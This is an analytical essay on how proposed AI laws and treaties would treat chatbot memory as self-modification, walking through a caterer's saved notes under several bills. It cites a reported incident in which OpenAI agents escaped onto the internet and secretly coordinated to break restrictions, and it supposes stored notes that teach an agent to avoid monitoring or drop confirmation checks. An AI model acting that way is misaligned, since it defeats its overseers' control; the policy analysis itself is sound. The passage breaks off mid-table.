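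Section 510 of the New York State Assembly's bill might cover task lessons in bulk. It requires developers to disclose high-risk systems by applying for a licence, and it extends this duty to "expansions of the system's capabilities" without mentioning code. A single note about prices hardly expands what a general assistant can do, but a library of several hundred tested skills, like the one in *Memento-Skills*, might. However, the requirement that a company wait for consent before a change is in section 519, not section 510.

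### The missing weights

This view would cover changes to both weights and code, but A3356 never mentions weights. The bill does not define source code either, and in its ordinary sense the term means what programmers write, which excludes weights produced by training. A company could therefore retrain its model to answer medical questions quite differently, a larger change than any caterer's note could make. If it left the code alone, it would not need consent under section 519.

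Other parts of the bill support a wider meaning of "source code". Section 518 makes it a crime to let the source code of a high-risk system spread beyond control, and someone copying a large language model would most want its weights. Given that purpose, "source code" should include them. But companies could face penalties under the bill, and they should not have to guess what it covers. A drafter who held this view would add "or model weights" to remove the doubt.

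### Profiles, high-risk systems and prohibited ones

Section 519 applies only to high-risk systems, and the contents of a user's memory could also matter by helping to put the assistant in that class. Under section 501(2)(d), high-risk systems include those designed to "psychologically profile individuals" for targeted advertising, behavioural prediction, or the manipulation of user experiences and interactions.

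Little in the caterer's profile is psychology. A fuller profile of someone's relationships, interests and working style comes closer, but the bill does not define "psychology". The clause would easily cover a company that used its profiles to choose advertisements. If the company used them only to make answers more relevant, the outcome would depend on whether "manipulation" means deceiving people or adjusting what they see, which would include nearly all personalisation. The clause requires one of three purposes, but the introduction to the list adds to the uncertainty by covering systems that do these things "on purpose or without purpose".

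An automatic profile could therefore make an assistant high-risk, but the large assistants might well be high-risk without one. The general definition covers systems whose capabilities can cause significant emotional, psychological, financial or privacy harm, and the list also includes systems designed to assist decisions in any government agency. The secretary could argue on those grounds that ChatGPT is high-risk even with its memory switched off.

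High-risk status would require a licence, an outside ethics board of at least five people and regular inspection, but it would not make each revision of a profile a modification. The bill's definition of an advanced AI system includes software that can "learn from and adapt to new data or situations autonomously", which describes an assistant that revises its own notes. Similarly, this ability helps bring the product within the bill, but the assistant can use it without the secretary's consent.

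Section 530 contains the bill's outright prohibitions, and a person who knowingly operates a prohibited system commits a felony. The section forbids five things:

- subliminal techniques meant to distort behaviour in harmful ways
- physical or emotional harm without a valid law-enforcement or self-defence purpose
- predictions about a person that lead to unjustified interference with that person's interests
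- unlawful collection, retention or sharing of sensitive personal information
- autonomous weapons without meaningful human control

None of these rules is about a system that changes its own code, weights or memory. A company that unlawfully kept someone's health details would break the rule on sensitive information whether it stored them in an automatic profile or a spreadsheet.

### New behaviour from a frozen model

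The main objection to the narrow view is that a frozen model can acquire lasting new behaviour from stored text. The caterer's assistant will keep checking the units in supplier quotes until someone deletes the note. Adding the same check to the code would count as a modification under section 519, because it would alter how the system makes decisions. The note has the same effect on the caterer's orders but needs no consent. Researchers who treat memory as a kind of learning see little reason to distinguish lessons by where they are stored. Experiments have measured how large the gains from such notes can be.

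A company could also exploit the difference by obtaining consent once for a program that loads written directions, then distributing new directions that give every user new functions. The code and weights would still match the approved versions, but the secretary would never have reviewed the new functions.

Supporters of the narrow view can reply that a rule covering stored text has no obvious limit. A pasted document, a web page and the previous message in a chat all change what a model does next. Even if the rule covered only text that lasts, A3356 would become unworkable. Modifications have to happen before release, so an assistant could not save a note about a user's allergy during a live conversation. Section 527 requires operators to keep a backup of every version of a system. If each user's notes were part of the system, each new note would create another version. Companies would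 also struggle to tell in advance which sentences needed consent, and would risk civil penalties of up to their gains from a violation or the damage it caused, whichever was greater.

This reply is convincing for a user's peanut allergy but much less so for instructions that a company sends to everyone. Those instructions are the same for every user and change only when the company changes them, so an inspector can fingerprint them as easily as the weights. A rule that covered weights, source code and any instructions the company supplies to all users would close the loophole and be just as easy to check. It would also settle whether the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation count.

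Lessons that an assistant writes for itself in individual accounts are harder to deal with, because they differ from user to user and change during use. A regulator could still learn of them under A3356. Section 517 has the secretary review a system's outcomes as well as its code, and section 524 requires the company to keep a log of each time the system operates for ten years. But these checks come after the assistant has started to act on a lesson, perhaps months later. To require approval beforehand, the rule would have to cover the lessons themselves, and the regulator would then have no fixed file to compare.

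## The view that any lasting change in behaviour counts

On the broadest view of self-modification, an AI system includes the notes it keeps, so it modifies itself whenever it writes a note that has a lasting effect on its behaviour. In March, a caterer's AI assistant treated a price per case and a price per kilogram as if they were the same. By June, it checked the units first. On this view, the assistant modified itself between March and June, regardless of where it stored the change.

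### The model and its notes as one system

People who use an assistant interact with more than its weights. The caterer's reply in June came from the weights, the company's instructions and four stored lines, and a tester who ran the same model without those lines would have got a different reply. An assistant's notes can therefore change its behaviour after a regulator has approved it.

Researchers who study agents often define an agent to include its memory. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) write an agent's policy, the rule that takes it from a request to a series of actions, as a function π(θ, h) of the model's weights, θ, and its harness, h. The harness includes the agent's memory, skills, hidden instructions and control code, so an agent with frozen weights learns by updating h.

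By this definition, the caterer had a different agent in June than in March, although θ had not changed. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) likewise defines the policy as depending on both the model and its context, and counts memory as part of the context.

A second argument is that a lesson can move from a saved note into the model's weights. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that keep learning, proposes that experience should enter short-term memory first, collect in long-term memory, and gradually pass into the weights. Suppose a company did this with the caterer's lesson about units. The assistant saves a note in March and starts checking units. In September the company trains the lesson into the weights and deletes the note, and the assistant keeps checking units as before. On the narrow view, the assistant was modified only in September, even though its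 behaviour changed in March.

A defender of the narrow view can answer that what happened in September matters more, because the lesson now reaches every user and is hard to remove. That is true, but it affects how serious a change is, not whether one happened. A better answer is that people can move their notes from one company's assistant to another's, so the notes seem to belong to the customer rather than form part of either system. But programs can also be moved between computers, and a program still helps determine what each computer does.

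This view is limited to changes that last. A pasted document affects the next reply but not next week's conversation. Gao and colleagues exclude such temporary effects, and *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a comparison of ten agent designs, groups an agent that sees only its recent history with one that keeps nothing. A rule based on this view would not have to cover every message in a chat.

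### How researchers define self-evolution

Researchers disagree about whether saving a note counts as self-modification, and they did not write their definitions for legislators. Gao and colleagues define a self-evolving agent as one that changes its parameters, context, tools or architecture in response to its own experience, in order to do better later. The change must persist, and the agent must be able to start the learning itself.

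They apply this loosely and include early forms that they call "proto-evolution". Their table of examples lists Mem0, a memory system that picks out important facts from recent dialogue, then adds them, merges them with older entries or deletes entries they contradict. Claude does something similar with its topic files. An assistant that records a peanut allergy without being asked would therefore seem to count as evolving its memory.

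*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software, sets a stricter test. It distinguishes a change to the agent from a change to the work it produces. By that distinction, the caterer's assistant corrected its work when it redid the supplier sum, and changed itself when it stored the rule about units. But the survey says that "storage alone is insufficient". The agent must also use the note again, and its later work must be better than it would have been without the note.

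That last condition would be awkward in a ban. An inspector could find the note about units in a minute, but to show that the assistant had improved, the inspector would have to test it on a batch of supplier quotes with and without the note. The company would not know whether it had broken the law until someone ran that test.

Zhou and colleagues also rank changes by depth. An agent's memory, skills, tools and context are the shallowest level, and people can usually edit them one at a time. Changes to its control structure go deeper, and changes to its weights go deepest. A lesson stored in the weights can affect more decisions and is harder to trace or reverse. Someone could accept this ranking and still count writing a note as self-modification, though of the mildest kind. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), which divides an agent into prompt, memory and parameters, notes that an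 agent improving its own prompt is still limited by its context window and its frozen model.

Of these works, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes the largest claim for memory, presenting it as a route to recursive self-improvement without changing the base model. It describes an inner loop, in which the agent updates what it has stored, and an outer loop, in which it uses its results to change how it writes, finds and discards memories, so that it gets better at learning. Today's chatbots run something like the inner loop, but as far as the companies have disclosed, their engineers make the outer loop's changes, as when OpenAI replaced the first version of dreaming with a stronger one. If a ban used "recursive self-improvement" without defining it, a lawyer could still cite the paper's use of the term to argue that the ban covers some memory systems.

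The same work sorts stored experience into facts, procedures, and records of what happened. The peanut allergy is a fact, and the check on units is a procedure. "Give blunt criticism of drafts" fits none of these well, because it records what the caterer wants rather than something the assistant has found out.

Chen and colleagues share the broad picture of an agent but use the word "self-modification" more narrowly. They tested three ways for an agent to learn while its model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, stayed frozen, and each improved the agent slightly on average. ReasoningBank, which they class as "experience augmentation", stores lessons from finished tasks and fetches the most similar one when a new task arrives. GEPA rewrites a section of the agent's hidden instructions. Meta-Harness uses a coding agent to edit the instructions, the memory and skill files, and the control code. Chen and colleagues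 call GEPA and Meta-Harness self-modifying because their edits apply to every later task.

They do not discuss consumer chatbots, but their distinction would divide chatbot memory features in an unexpected way. An allergy note that the service fetches only for recipes resembles ReasoningBank. Claude's old daily summary, which went into nearly every new chat, looks more like self-modification. A company facing a ban on AI that "self-modifies" could use this terminology to defend its list of notes but would have more trouble defending a profile.

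### Three red lines on self-improvement

In March 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They agreed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that an AI system must never be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This wording doesn't mention weights or code, and it applies to memory if "itself" includes stored notes.

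The wording is stricter than it looks. It forbids the ability to save an improvement without human approval, so a company could not defend an assistant by pointing out that its users happened to approve their notes. It also requires the human to assist, which rules out a process that runs unattended with someone's general permission.

The statement is not law. It calls on national regulators to adopt matching rules and places the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* later repeated the demand for such proof from developers of the most advanced systems. On the broad view, a company with a memory feature would have to prove that its assistant cannot improve through its notes without a person's approval and help. This would be hard to prove because the feature exists to make later answers better.

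The scientists probably used "improve" to mean a gain in general ability, and almost certainly didn't mean any lasting change in behaviour. The next sentence of their statement extends the red line to exact copies of a system and to new systems "of similar or greater abilities", and the statement opens with catastrophic risks to humanity. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the research organisation FAR.AI describes the target as AI that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive".

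Later texts changed the wording. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, gives several examples of possible prohibitions on its website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*. One would ban systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This example adds the threshold "significantly" and drops the requirement of assistance. The organisers say they endorse no specific red line.

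The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), produced at a January meeting in New Orleans, prohibits developers from designing AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve". It has no approval clause, so a person's consent would take a system outside the ban only if it made the improvement no longer autonomous.

None of these texts mentions chatbot memory. The verdicts in this table are interpretations of the texts' wording, and they depend on the assumptions that notes are part of the system and that "improve" can mean becoming more useful to one person.

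| | Beijing statement | Global Call's example | Pro-Human Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved fact | Inside, unless saving it requires the user's approval and help | Outside, because one fact is not a significant improvement | Outside if the user asks for it; arguable if the model saves it unasked |
| Automatic profile | Inside, because nobody helps with each revision | Arguable, depending on how much the profile improves answers and whether switching memory on is authorisation | Inside, because the service writes it alone |
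| Standing instruction | Probably outside, because the assistant becomes different and not better | Outside, for the same reason | Outside, for the same reason |
| Task lesson | Inside, unless saving it requires approval as well as help | Outside for one lesson; arguable for a large library | Inside if the assistant writes lessons unasked |

Whether the three texts cover the saved fact depends first on what "improve" means. If it means a gain in general ability, none of them covers the peanut note, regardless of approval. If it means greater usefulness, coverage depends on whether the note was approved. A user who types "remember that I can't eat peanuts" approves the note and helps to write it. The caterer only mentioned her allergy, and the model saved it without being asked.

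Whether a ban covers the automatic profile depends mostly on what counts as "approval". The update from 60 guests to 80 plainly improved the assistant's advice, and the caterer may not have known about it. She did leave the memory feature on, which might count as authorisation under the Global Call's wording. But it isn't assistance, so the same profile would still breach the Beijing wording. Oddly, a ban on improvement doesn't apply when a profile makes the assistant worse, as when Gemini wrongly infers from photographs that a parent loves golf.

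Whether the ban covers the standing instruction, "Give blunt criticism of drafts", also depends on the word "improve", but here the result is the opposite. The instruction falls outside the ban because bluntness is a matter of taste. It changes the assistant's behaviour across more tasks than any of the other notes, so if the ban used the word "modify" instead, this would be one of the clearest cases covered, and only the user's approval could exempt it.

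The task lesson is the clearest improvement of the four, since anyone comparing suppliers would benefit from it. The Beijing statement requires both human approval and assistance. The caterer gave assistance when she pointed out the mistake, but she never approved a rule for handling future quotes, and the service didn't ask her to.

### Cookies, spam filters and feeds

If any lasting change in behaviour counts as self-modification, much ordinary software modifies itself. A website leaves a cookie, a small file, in a visitor's browser and shows that person a different page next week. A spam filter adjusts when someone marks a message as junk, and a video feed changes with what its viewer watches. A definition that covers both these systems and AI that redesigns itself seems too broad to be useful.

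The conditions that Gao and colleagues set exclude the cookie, because the site doesn't get better at anything by reading it. Spam filters are harder to exclude, because they learn from experience and keep what they have learned in order to sort mail better. A filter fails the conditions only if a person has to mark each message. Some feeds meet every condition. They show a viewer a few unfamiliar videos to find out what the viewer likes, which is the kind of exploration that the survey's definition requires.

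A better reply is that the narrow view has the same problem. Many filters and feeds store what they learn as numerical parameters, so a filter that adjusts after each junk message changes its own weights, which the caterer's assistant never did. Under either view, drafters need a further limit to exclude such software, and the obvious one is to cover only advanced, general-purpose AI.

If a ban combined this view with a threshold for capable systems, a spam filter could retrain itself every hour, but ChatGPT could not remember a user's peanut allergy. Claude and Gemini would face the same restriction, because all three chatbots run on some of the most capable models in existence. Treating chatbots and filters differently makes some sense, since a filter's learning can affect only how it sorts mail, while a stored instruction can affect anything an assistant does, including work with a user's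 email and files. But forbidding an assistant to remember an allergy is absurd, and the view can't avoid that result without adding a separate test of risk or importance.

### Where the self ends

The other objection is that "itself" has no settled meaning. If an assistant's notes count as part of it, then the Gmail account that Gemini reads or the web pages that an assistant looks up might count too. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a critical essay on AI that builds better AI, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is and suggests that where people draw a system's boundaries affects how well they understand what it can do.

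The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, draws the boundary elsewhere. It would have a federal centre track how AI systems research and develop "subsequent AI models", according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The bill treats the improving system as a line of models, each of which helps to build the next. A single assistant could fill its memory for years without affecting that line. Gao and colleagues broaden the system in a different way, by letting one agent system contain several models working together.

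The best reply is to define the boundary by what the system does with the text. On this test, stored text belongs to the system if the system writes it, the service keeps it, and the system later reads it back to decide how to act. All four of the caterer's notes qualify. An email from her supplier and custom instructions she typed herself don't, because the assistant didn't write them. The test also matches the distinction Zhou and colleagues make between an agent and its work. A menu the assistant drafted in March remains the caterer's menu, even if the assistant reads it again in June.

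The test is harder to apply to agents with access to files. Suppose an assistant saves a spreadsheet of supplier prices in the caterer's online folder, along with a page of advice to itself on reading quotes. It wrote both files and may read both again. The page of advice is a memory only because of its purpose, so an inspector would have to open the files and judge. This is a real difficulty, but inspectors applying the narrow view would face a similar one whenever they had to decide whether a company's hidden instructions count as source code.

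Salvaggio raises a different difficulty by quoting a technical paper's claim that every improvement loop assumes "some signal can substitute for human judgment". In the supplier case, nothing substituted for human judgment, because the caterer herself noticed that the sum was wrong. Without her the assistant would have had nothing to learn, so one could say that she improved it and it merely wrote down the result. This argument works well for lessons that begin with a user's correction, but it fails for dreaming and for agents like the one in *Memento-Skills*, which don't wait for a user to correct them.

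Even if everyone agreed on a boundary, it could still be unclear how many selves there are. If the system is the shared model plus one person's notes, then ChatGPT is more than a billion systems, and the note about peanuts is a noticeable change to one of them. If the system is the whole service, that note is a negligible change, while the switch from saved notes to automatic profiles was a very large one. The words "improve itself" fit both definitions, but a regulator would have billions of small modifications to approve under the first and perhaps a few each year under the second.

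## The view that only faster AI development or weaker human control counts

Supporters of a third view think a ban on self-modifying AI should cover a change to a system only if it speeds up the development of more capable AI or makes the system harder for people to control. They don't think it matters where the system stores the change. A note about a caterer's peanut allergy has neither effect, so the ban shouldn't cover it, even if the company had trained the allergy into the model's weights. The ban should cover a one-line note on how an agent can avoid its company's monitoring, even if the note is in the same file as the allergy.

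The politicians behind the recent bills in Congress mostly take this view. They warn about AI that escapes human control or builds its own successors. They have difficulty putting that worry into terms a company can apply before it makes a change, and some of their wording could cover an ordinary memory feature.

### Why effects matter more than storage

According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet on their own that July, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice this activity. In one of the messages, an agent said it had found a "shared message board".

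If those agents ran on frozen models, as most agents do, their weights stayed the same. They influenced each other by writing text and reading it back, which is also how a chatbot remembers an allergy. Only a rule about effects would separate the agents' message board from a chatbot's note about a peanut allergy. A ban limited to weights and code could miss the message board, and a ban on every lasting change in behaviour would treat both the same way.

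Changes to weights vary just as much. A company might retrain a model to spell Welsh place names correctly, or to design and run AI experiments. The second kind of training is more worrying because its benefits can feed back into AI development. Suppose that people need 12 months to build the next model, and that each new model lets its makers build the following one in three-quarters of the time. The models then take 12 months, 9 months, about 7 months and so on. With T for the first period and r for the ratio between one period and the next, the total time for an endless series is

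T / (1 − r) = 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months

If every model took 12 months, the same 48 months would produce four. Shortages of chips and electricity would end the pattern long before it reached infinity, but even a few rounds would give regulators much less time to react. Saving a note about a user's allergy does not reduce the time regulators have.

There is already some evidence of feedback. In November 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason reports that METR attributed most of this increase in speed to the use of AI in research.

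The view also counts changes that weaken human control, which could be dangerous even if they don't make AI more capable. People correct an AI system by retraining it, restricting what it can reach, replacing it or switching it off. A change that defeats one of these methods makes later mistakes harder to fix. Stored text can do this because when a company releases a new model, the new model reads the notes the old one wrote. This is useful when a note records a user's allergy, but if a note explained how to avoid monitoring, replacing the model would not remove it.

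A rule about effects would also close the loophole in New York's A3356. If the law applied to new behaviour that accelerated AI research, a company could not avoid it by moving that behaviour from source code into written directions.

### How far back a ban reaches

The simplest law of this kind would ban only the end result. A bill in the United Kingdom targets superintelligent AI. A supporter of the ban described such AI as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command" in a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

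None of the caterer's four notes would make an assistant superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence alone would cover none of them, however it defined "system" or "modify". But such a ban might apply too late. If an AI can already seize control of critical infrastructure, its developer may be unable to obey an order to switch it off. Many drafters therefore want to forbid earlier steps too, and the earlier the steps they forbid, the more likely they are to include memory.

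A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes back some way. *Article II*, which contains its definitions, describes superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It then defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of anyone creating such a system, including precursor steps that later articles set out. One way to write the test is

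increase in risk = P(superintelligence with the activity) − P(superintelligence without it)

where P means probability. For the peanut note the difference is zero. For a lesson about supplier quotes it is too small to matter. A large library of lessons on running AI experiments might produce a real difference, and officials would then have to decide whether it was substantial.

Nobody can measure these probabilities accurately. The treaty partly addresses this by presuming that AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the treaty's limits and the treaty's international agency has not authorised it. Officials would then not have to prove what the developer intended. Because both conditions must be met, the presumption would not apply to a company that improved its chatbot's memory while staying within the limits.

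### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders-Casar bill, S. 5493, applies earlier in AI development than the treaty does. It permanently bans superintelligence, bans systems with certain "precursor" traits, and temporarily pauses development of the most advanced AI.

The main definition in Sanders and Casar's bill became somewhat narrower before they introduced it. Their 3 September summary covered systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill they introduced on 23 September instead covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Neither definition concerns remembering a user.

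The precursor traits are a different matter. As Reason describes the text, a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and the ban extends to systems that a company uses only internally. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five of the six traits, all of which concern what a system is able to do:

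- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions and hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The sponsors' announcement of 3 September also named subverting shutdown commands as an ability that the bill would ban.

Four of the five traits fit the third view well because they describe dangerous things a system might do. The other, "modify its own functions" in Roll Call's paraphrase, describes a kind of change without specifying a required result. It is much closer to the broad view of self-modification, and it is the part of the bill most likely to cover chatbot memory.

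The accounts differ on what follows if a system has this trait. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, calls it a warning sign to watch for. Roll Call and Reason describe a ban on systems with precursor traits. Reason gives the prohibition in more detail, including its list of forbidden acts, so a ban seems the more likely reading. If a company with a memory feature only had to watch for the trait, it could keep the feature running and report on it, but under a ban it would have to remove the feature or argue that saving notes doesn't modify any "functions".

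That argument would be fairly good. Programmers call a named piece of code a function, and the caterer's notes don't change one unless the assistant stores its lesson about supplier quotes as a program. In everyday speech, a product's functions are the things it can do, such as searching the web or drafting an email. The assistant could already compare quotes, though badly, before it saved the lesson. The notes would clearly count only if "functions" means the way a system behaves, and the plainest example would then be "Give blunt criticism of drafts."

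American courts also tend to interpret an item in a list by looking at the items around it. Listed beside weapons design and hacking, a system that modifies its own functions sounds like something more serious than a chatbot that saves notes. When a criminal law remains truly ambiguous, courts are supposed to prefer the reading that favours the defendant.

The words "could lead to" protect companies less than they seem to. A company might say that a peanut note could never lead to superintelligence. A prosecutor could answer that Congress listed self-modification because it had decided that this trait could, so nobody needed to prove it for each product. The word "capacity" further weakens the company's defense if it applies to this trait, as it does in Roll Call's description. Claude can write to its memory from the day a customer opens an account, so it would have the capacity even with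 no notes stored. The company could reply that an assistant with an empty memory does not yet "display" anything.

Companies would have reason to be cautious long before a court settled any of this. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison in some cases. According to Reason, the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. If a lawyer warned in an email that memory might count as self-modification and the company ignored the warning, the email would be evidence against the company. Cappelletti also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but its wording still matters because later bills may borrow it.

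### An exemption for memory and a ban on the model

Congress could settle the argument about "functions" by adding a sentence to the bill saying that saved notes about users are not self-modification, but the assistants might still be illegal for another reason.

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the models that leading companies have already built. It cites the press release that accompanied the bill, in which the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether doubling the pace of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers systems that can "automate" research, and it does not qualify that word.

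If Reason is right, exempting memory features would not make ChatGPT legal. OpenAI would be forbidden to run the model even if it deleted every note that ChatGPT had saved. Read literally, the ban on funding such a system might even cover a customer's subscription fee, although a court would probably limit "fund" to investors and similar backers.

The criticism is serious but not conclusive. A press release is weak evidence of what a statute means, and the text as Reason quotes it doesn't specify how much of the process of AI research and development a system must automate to have the trait. If it must automate the whole process, from choosing a question to testing the finished model, current systems may fall short, since Claude was leading only 26% of that work at Anthropic as of September 2026. If automating any part is enough, the bill easily covers today's models, along with much older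 tools that complete a programmer's lines of code.

"Greatly accelerate" is no clearer. A standard formula gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work affected and s is the factor by which that share speeds up. As a rough illustration, if p is Anthropic's 26% and a memory feature made Claude 10% faster at that work (s = 1.1), research as a whole would go about 2.4% faster. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real figures could be higher, because the 26% is a share of tasks rather than time, and Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead.

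A gain of 2.4% is hardly a great acceleration, so a rule about the effect of each change would probably permit this memory feature. The third view began as a way of judging changes, but the bill's precursor ban applies it to whole systems. The ban covers a system based on everything it can do, whichever part is responsible. If Claude can already automate AI research without memory, then it can also do so with memory, and the ban would cover it however little the memory contributes.

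Casar told reporters on the day he and Sanders introduced the bill that it would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. He was talking about the pause rather than the ban on precursor traits, and he spoke almost two months before Reason published its criticism. His remarks suggest that he doesn't want to remove every existing assistant, but a company whose staff could face prison terms would want that intention written into the law.

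### Adding a memory feature during a pause

The bill's pause applies to AI systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations, meaning individual calculations, according to Stan. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in training as six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of text. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion pieces of text, would just pass the threshold:

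6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^25

The models behind the main assistants are very likely above the pause's training threshold. The threshold counts only operations used in training, so saving notes does not bring a smaller model within the pause. The pause would therefore cover a large model that remembered birthdays but not a small one with an excellent library of research skills. On the third view, it should cover the small model and not the large one. Legislators accept the threshold because companies can count operations before they finish a model, whereas nobody can be sure in advance what a model will be able to do.

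The pause would stop the development of advanced systems, starting at once and ending when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The caterer could presumably keep using an existing assistant, and it could keep saving her allergies and guest counts, since using a product is not developing it.

It is harder to say whether the pause would cover new memory features. If it had begun on 23 September 2026, when the sponsors introduced the bill, it would have been in force that November, when Google added its memory summary to Gemini. Google's engineers built something new for an advanced system, which is software development in the ordinary sense. Sanders's reasoning could support counting this work as development under the bill. He told reporters it was irresponsible to let companies make "these products even more advanced", and a product with better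 memory is arguably more advanced even if its model stays the same.

Other statements by the sponsors suggest that they mainly have new models in mind. In their September announcement, they complained that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each promised to stop under certain conditions and had done little about it, and they presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling its models or delay deploying new ones, and a memory summary neither scales a model nor deploys a new one. But the other two companies promised to halt or stop "development", the same broad word that causes the trouble in the bill. The sponsors' summary also says the pause would last until there were "model review processes", which suggests that the pause is meant for models rather than every button and settings page around them.

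The pause probably covers a new round of training that teaches a model to write better notes, but not storage that engineers add around a finished model. Many memory improvements could involve both. For example, an outsider could not tell whether the stronger version of OpenAI's dreaming in June 2026 needed a newly trained model or just new software.

The pause would also have perverse effects if a court took the broad reading. Blocking Google's memory summary would have made it harder for users to see and correct an automatic profile that Gemini could keep using. A company might hesitate to fix a fault that showed one customer's notes to another if the repair counted as development.

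After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. That could give officials some control over new memory features, much as New York's bill would have, but violators could face prison instead of the civil penalties in that bill.

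### Whether a stored instruction changes a core objective

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act comes closer to this view than the Sanders-Casar bill does. Khanna gave CNBC a summary of the bill in late September 2026. As Stan describes it, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own". The first ban addresses faster AI development, and the second addresses weaker human control. Khanna said he had based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR.

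The bill would also create an agency to license the training and deployment of models, with a focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would be among the first products it reviewed. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system.

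"Give blunt criticism of drafts" looks the most like an objective of all the caterer's notes, because it tells the assistant what to aim for when it reads a menu. But a language model has no file that lists its objectives. Training gives it general tendencies, such as trying to be helpful. The company's hidden instructions add priorities for a particular product, and each user then asks for particular things. The caterer's instruction is one of those requests. The assistant was trying to help her produce a good menu both before and after she gave the instruction, and bluntness is only a way of doing that, so it is hard to see how bluntness could be a "core" objective.

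She also asked for the change herself. The assistant worded and saved the note, but she chose criticism over praise, so the model did not act on its own. Either reason alone would put the instruction outside Khanna's ban.

A small change to the example makes it harder. Suppose the caterer allows the assistant to place orders with her suppliers, and it asks her to confirm each one. She clicks "yes" 40 times in a row. The background process that writes her profile adds a line:

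"Prefers orders to go out without confirmation."

She never said this, and she may have read every order carefully before she clicked. If the assistant now stops asking, an automatic profile has removed a check on how the assistant spends her money, without anyone deciding to remove it.

The note's effect depends on how the check works. If the ordering software refuses to send anything until the user clicks to approve it, the note has no effect, because the model cannot get past the software. If the only safeguard is a written instruction telling the model to ask first, the model may treat the note as permission to stop asking. An inspector therefore could not tell from the stored text alone whether the note is harmless or weakens human control.

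Even then, Khanna's wording might not cover it. "Containment" usually refers to barriers around a model, such as closed test environments and computers with no outside connection, and the summary says the new agency would set standards for these. A company could reasonably say that a caterer's confirmation step for chicken orders is a convenience, not a containment control. The same inferred line would be much more alarming in the account of an engineer who approves commands on a company's servers, since it might let an agent switch off its own monitoring. The same process produces both lines, but only the engineer's comes near what Khanna wants to prevent.

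### Casar's narrower bill

Casar has since proposed a law on recursive self-improvement (RSI) alone. In early November 2026, a day after METR published its estimate about Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI". He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a short bill on the subject would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. He described it as a limit that would apply until people had better control of the situation.

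A bill limited to the strict meaning of the term would not cover any of the caterer's four notes. It might also leave today's assistants legal, if helping human researchers did not count. But Reason reports that when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. That bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. If the drafters of a short bill filled the gap by copying the six precursor traits, they would include a system's ability to modify its own functions. The short bill could then cover memory as broadly as the longer one.

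### The four notes under each wording

The table shows how the main wordings would apply to the caterer's notes. These readings are interpretations, and they cover only the notes. An assistant could still be illegal because of the model it runs on.

| | Sanders-Casar bill: modifies its own functions | Sanders-Casar bill: automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Khanna's summary | Draft treaty |
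|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved fact | Probably outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
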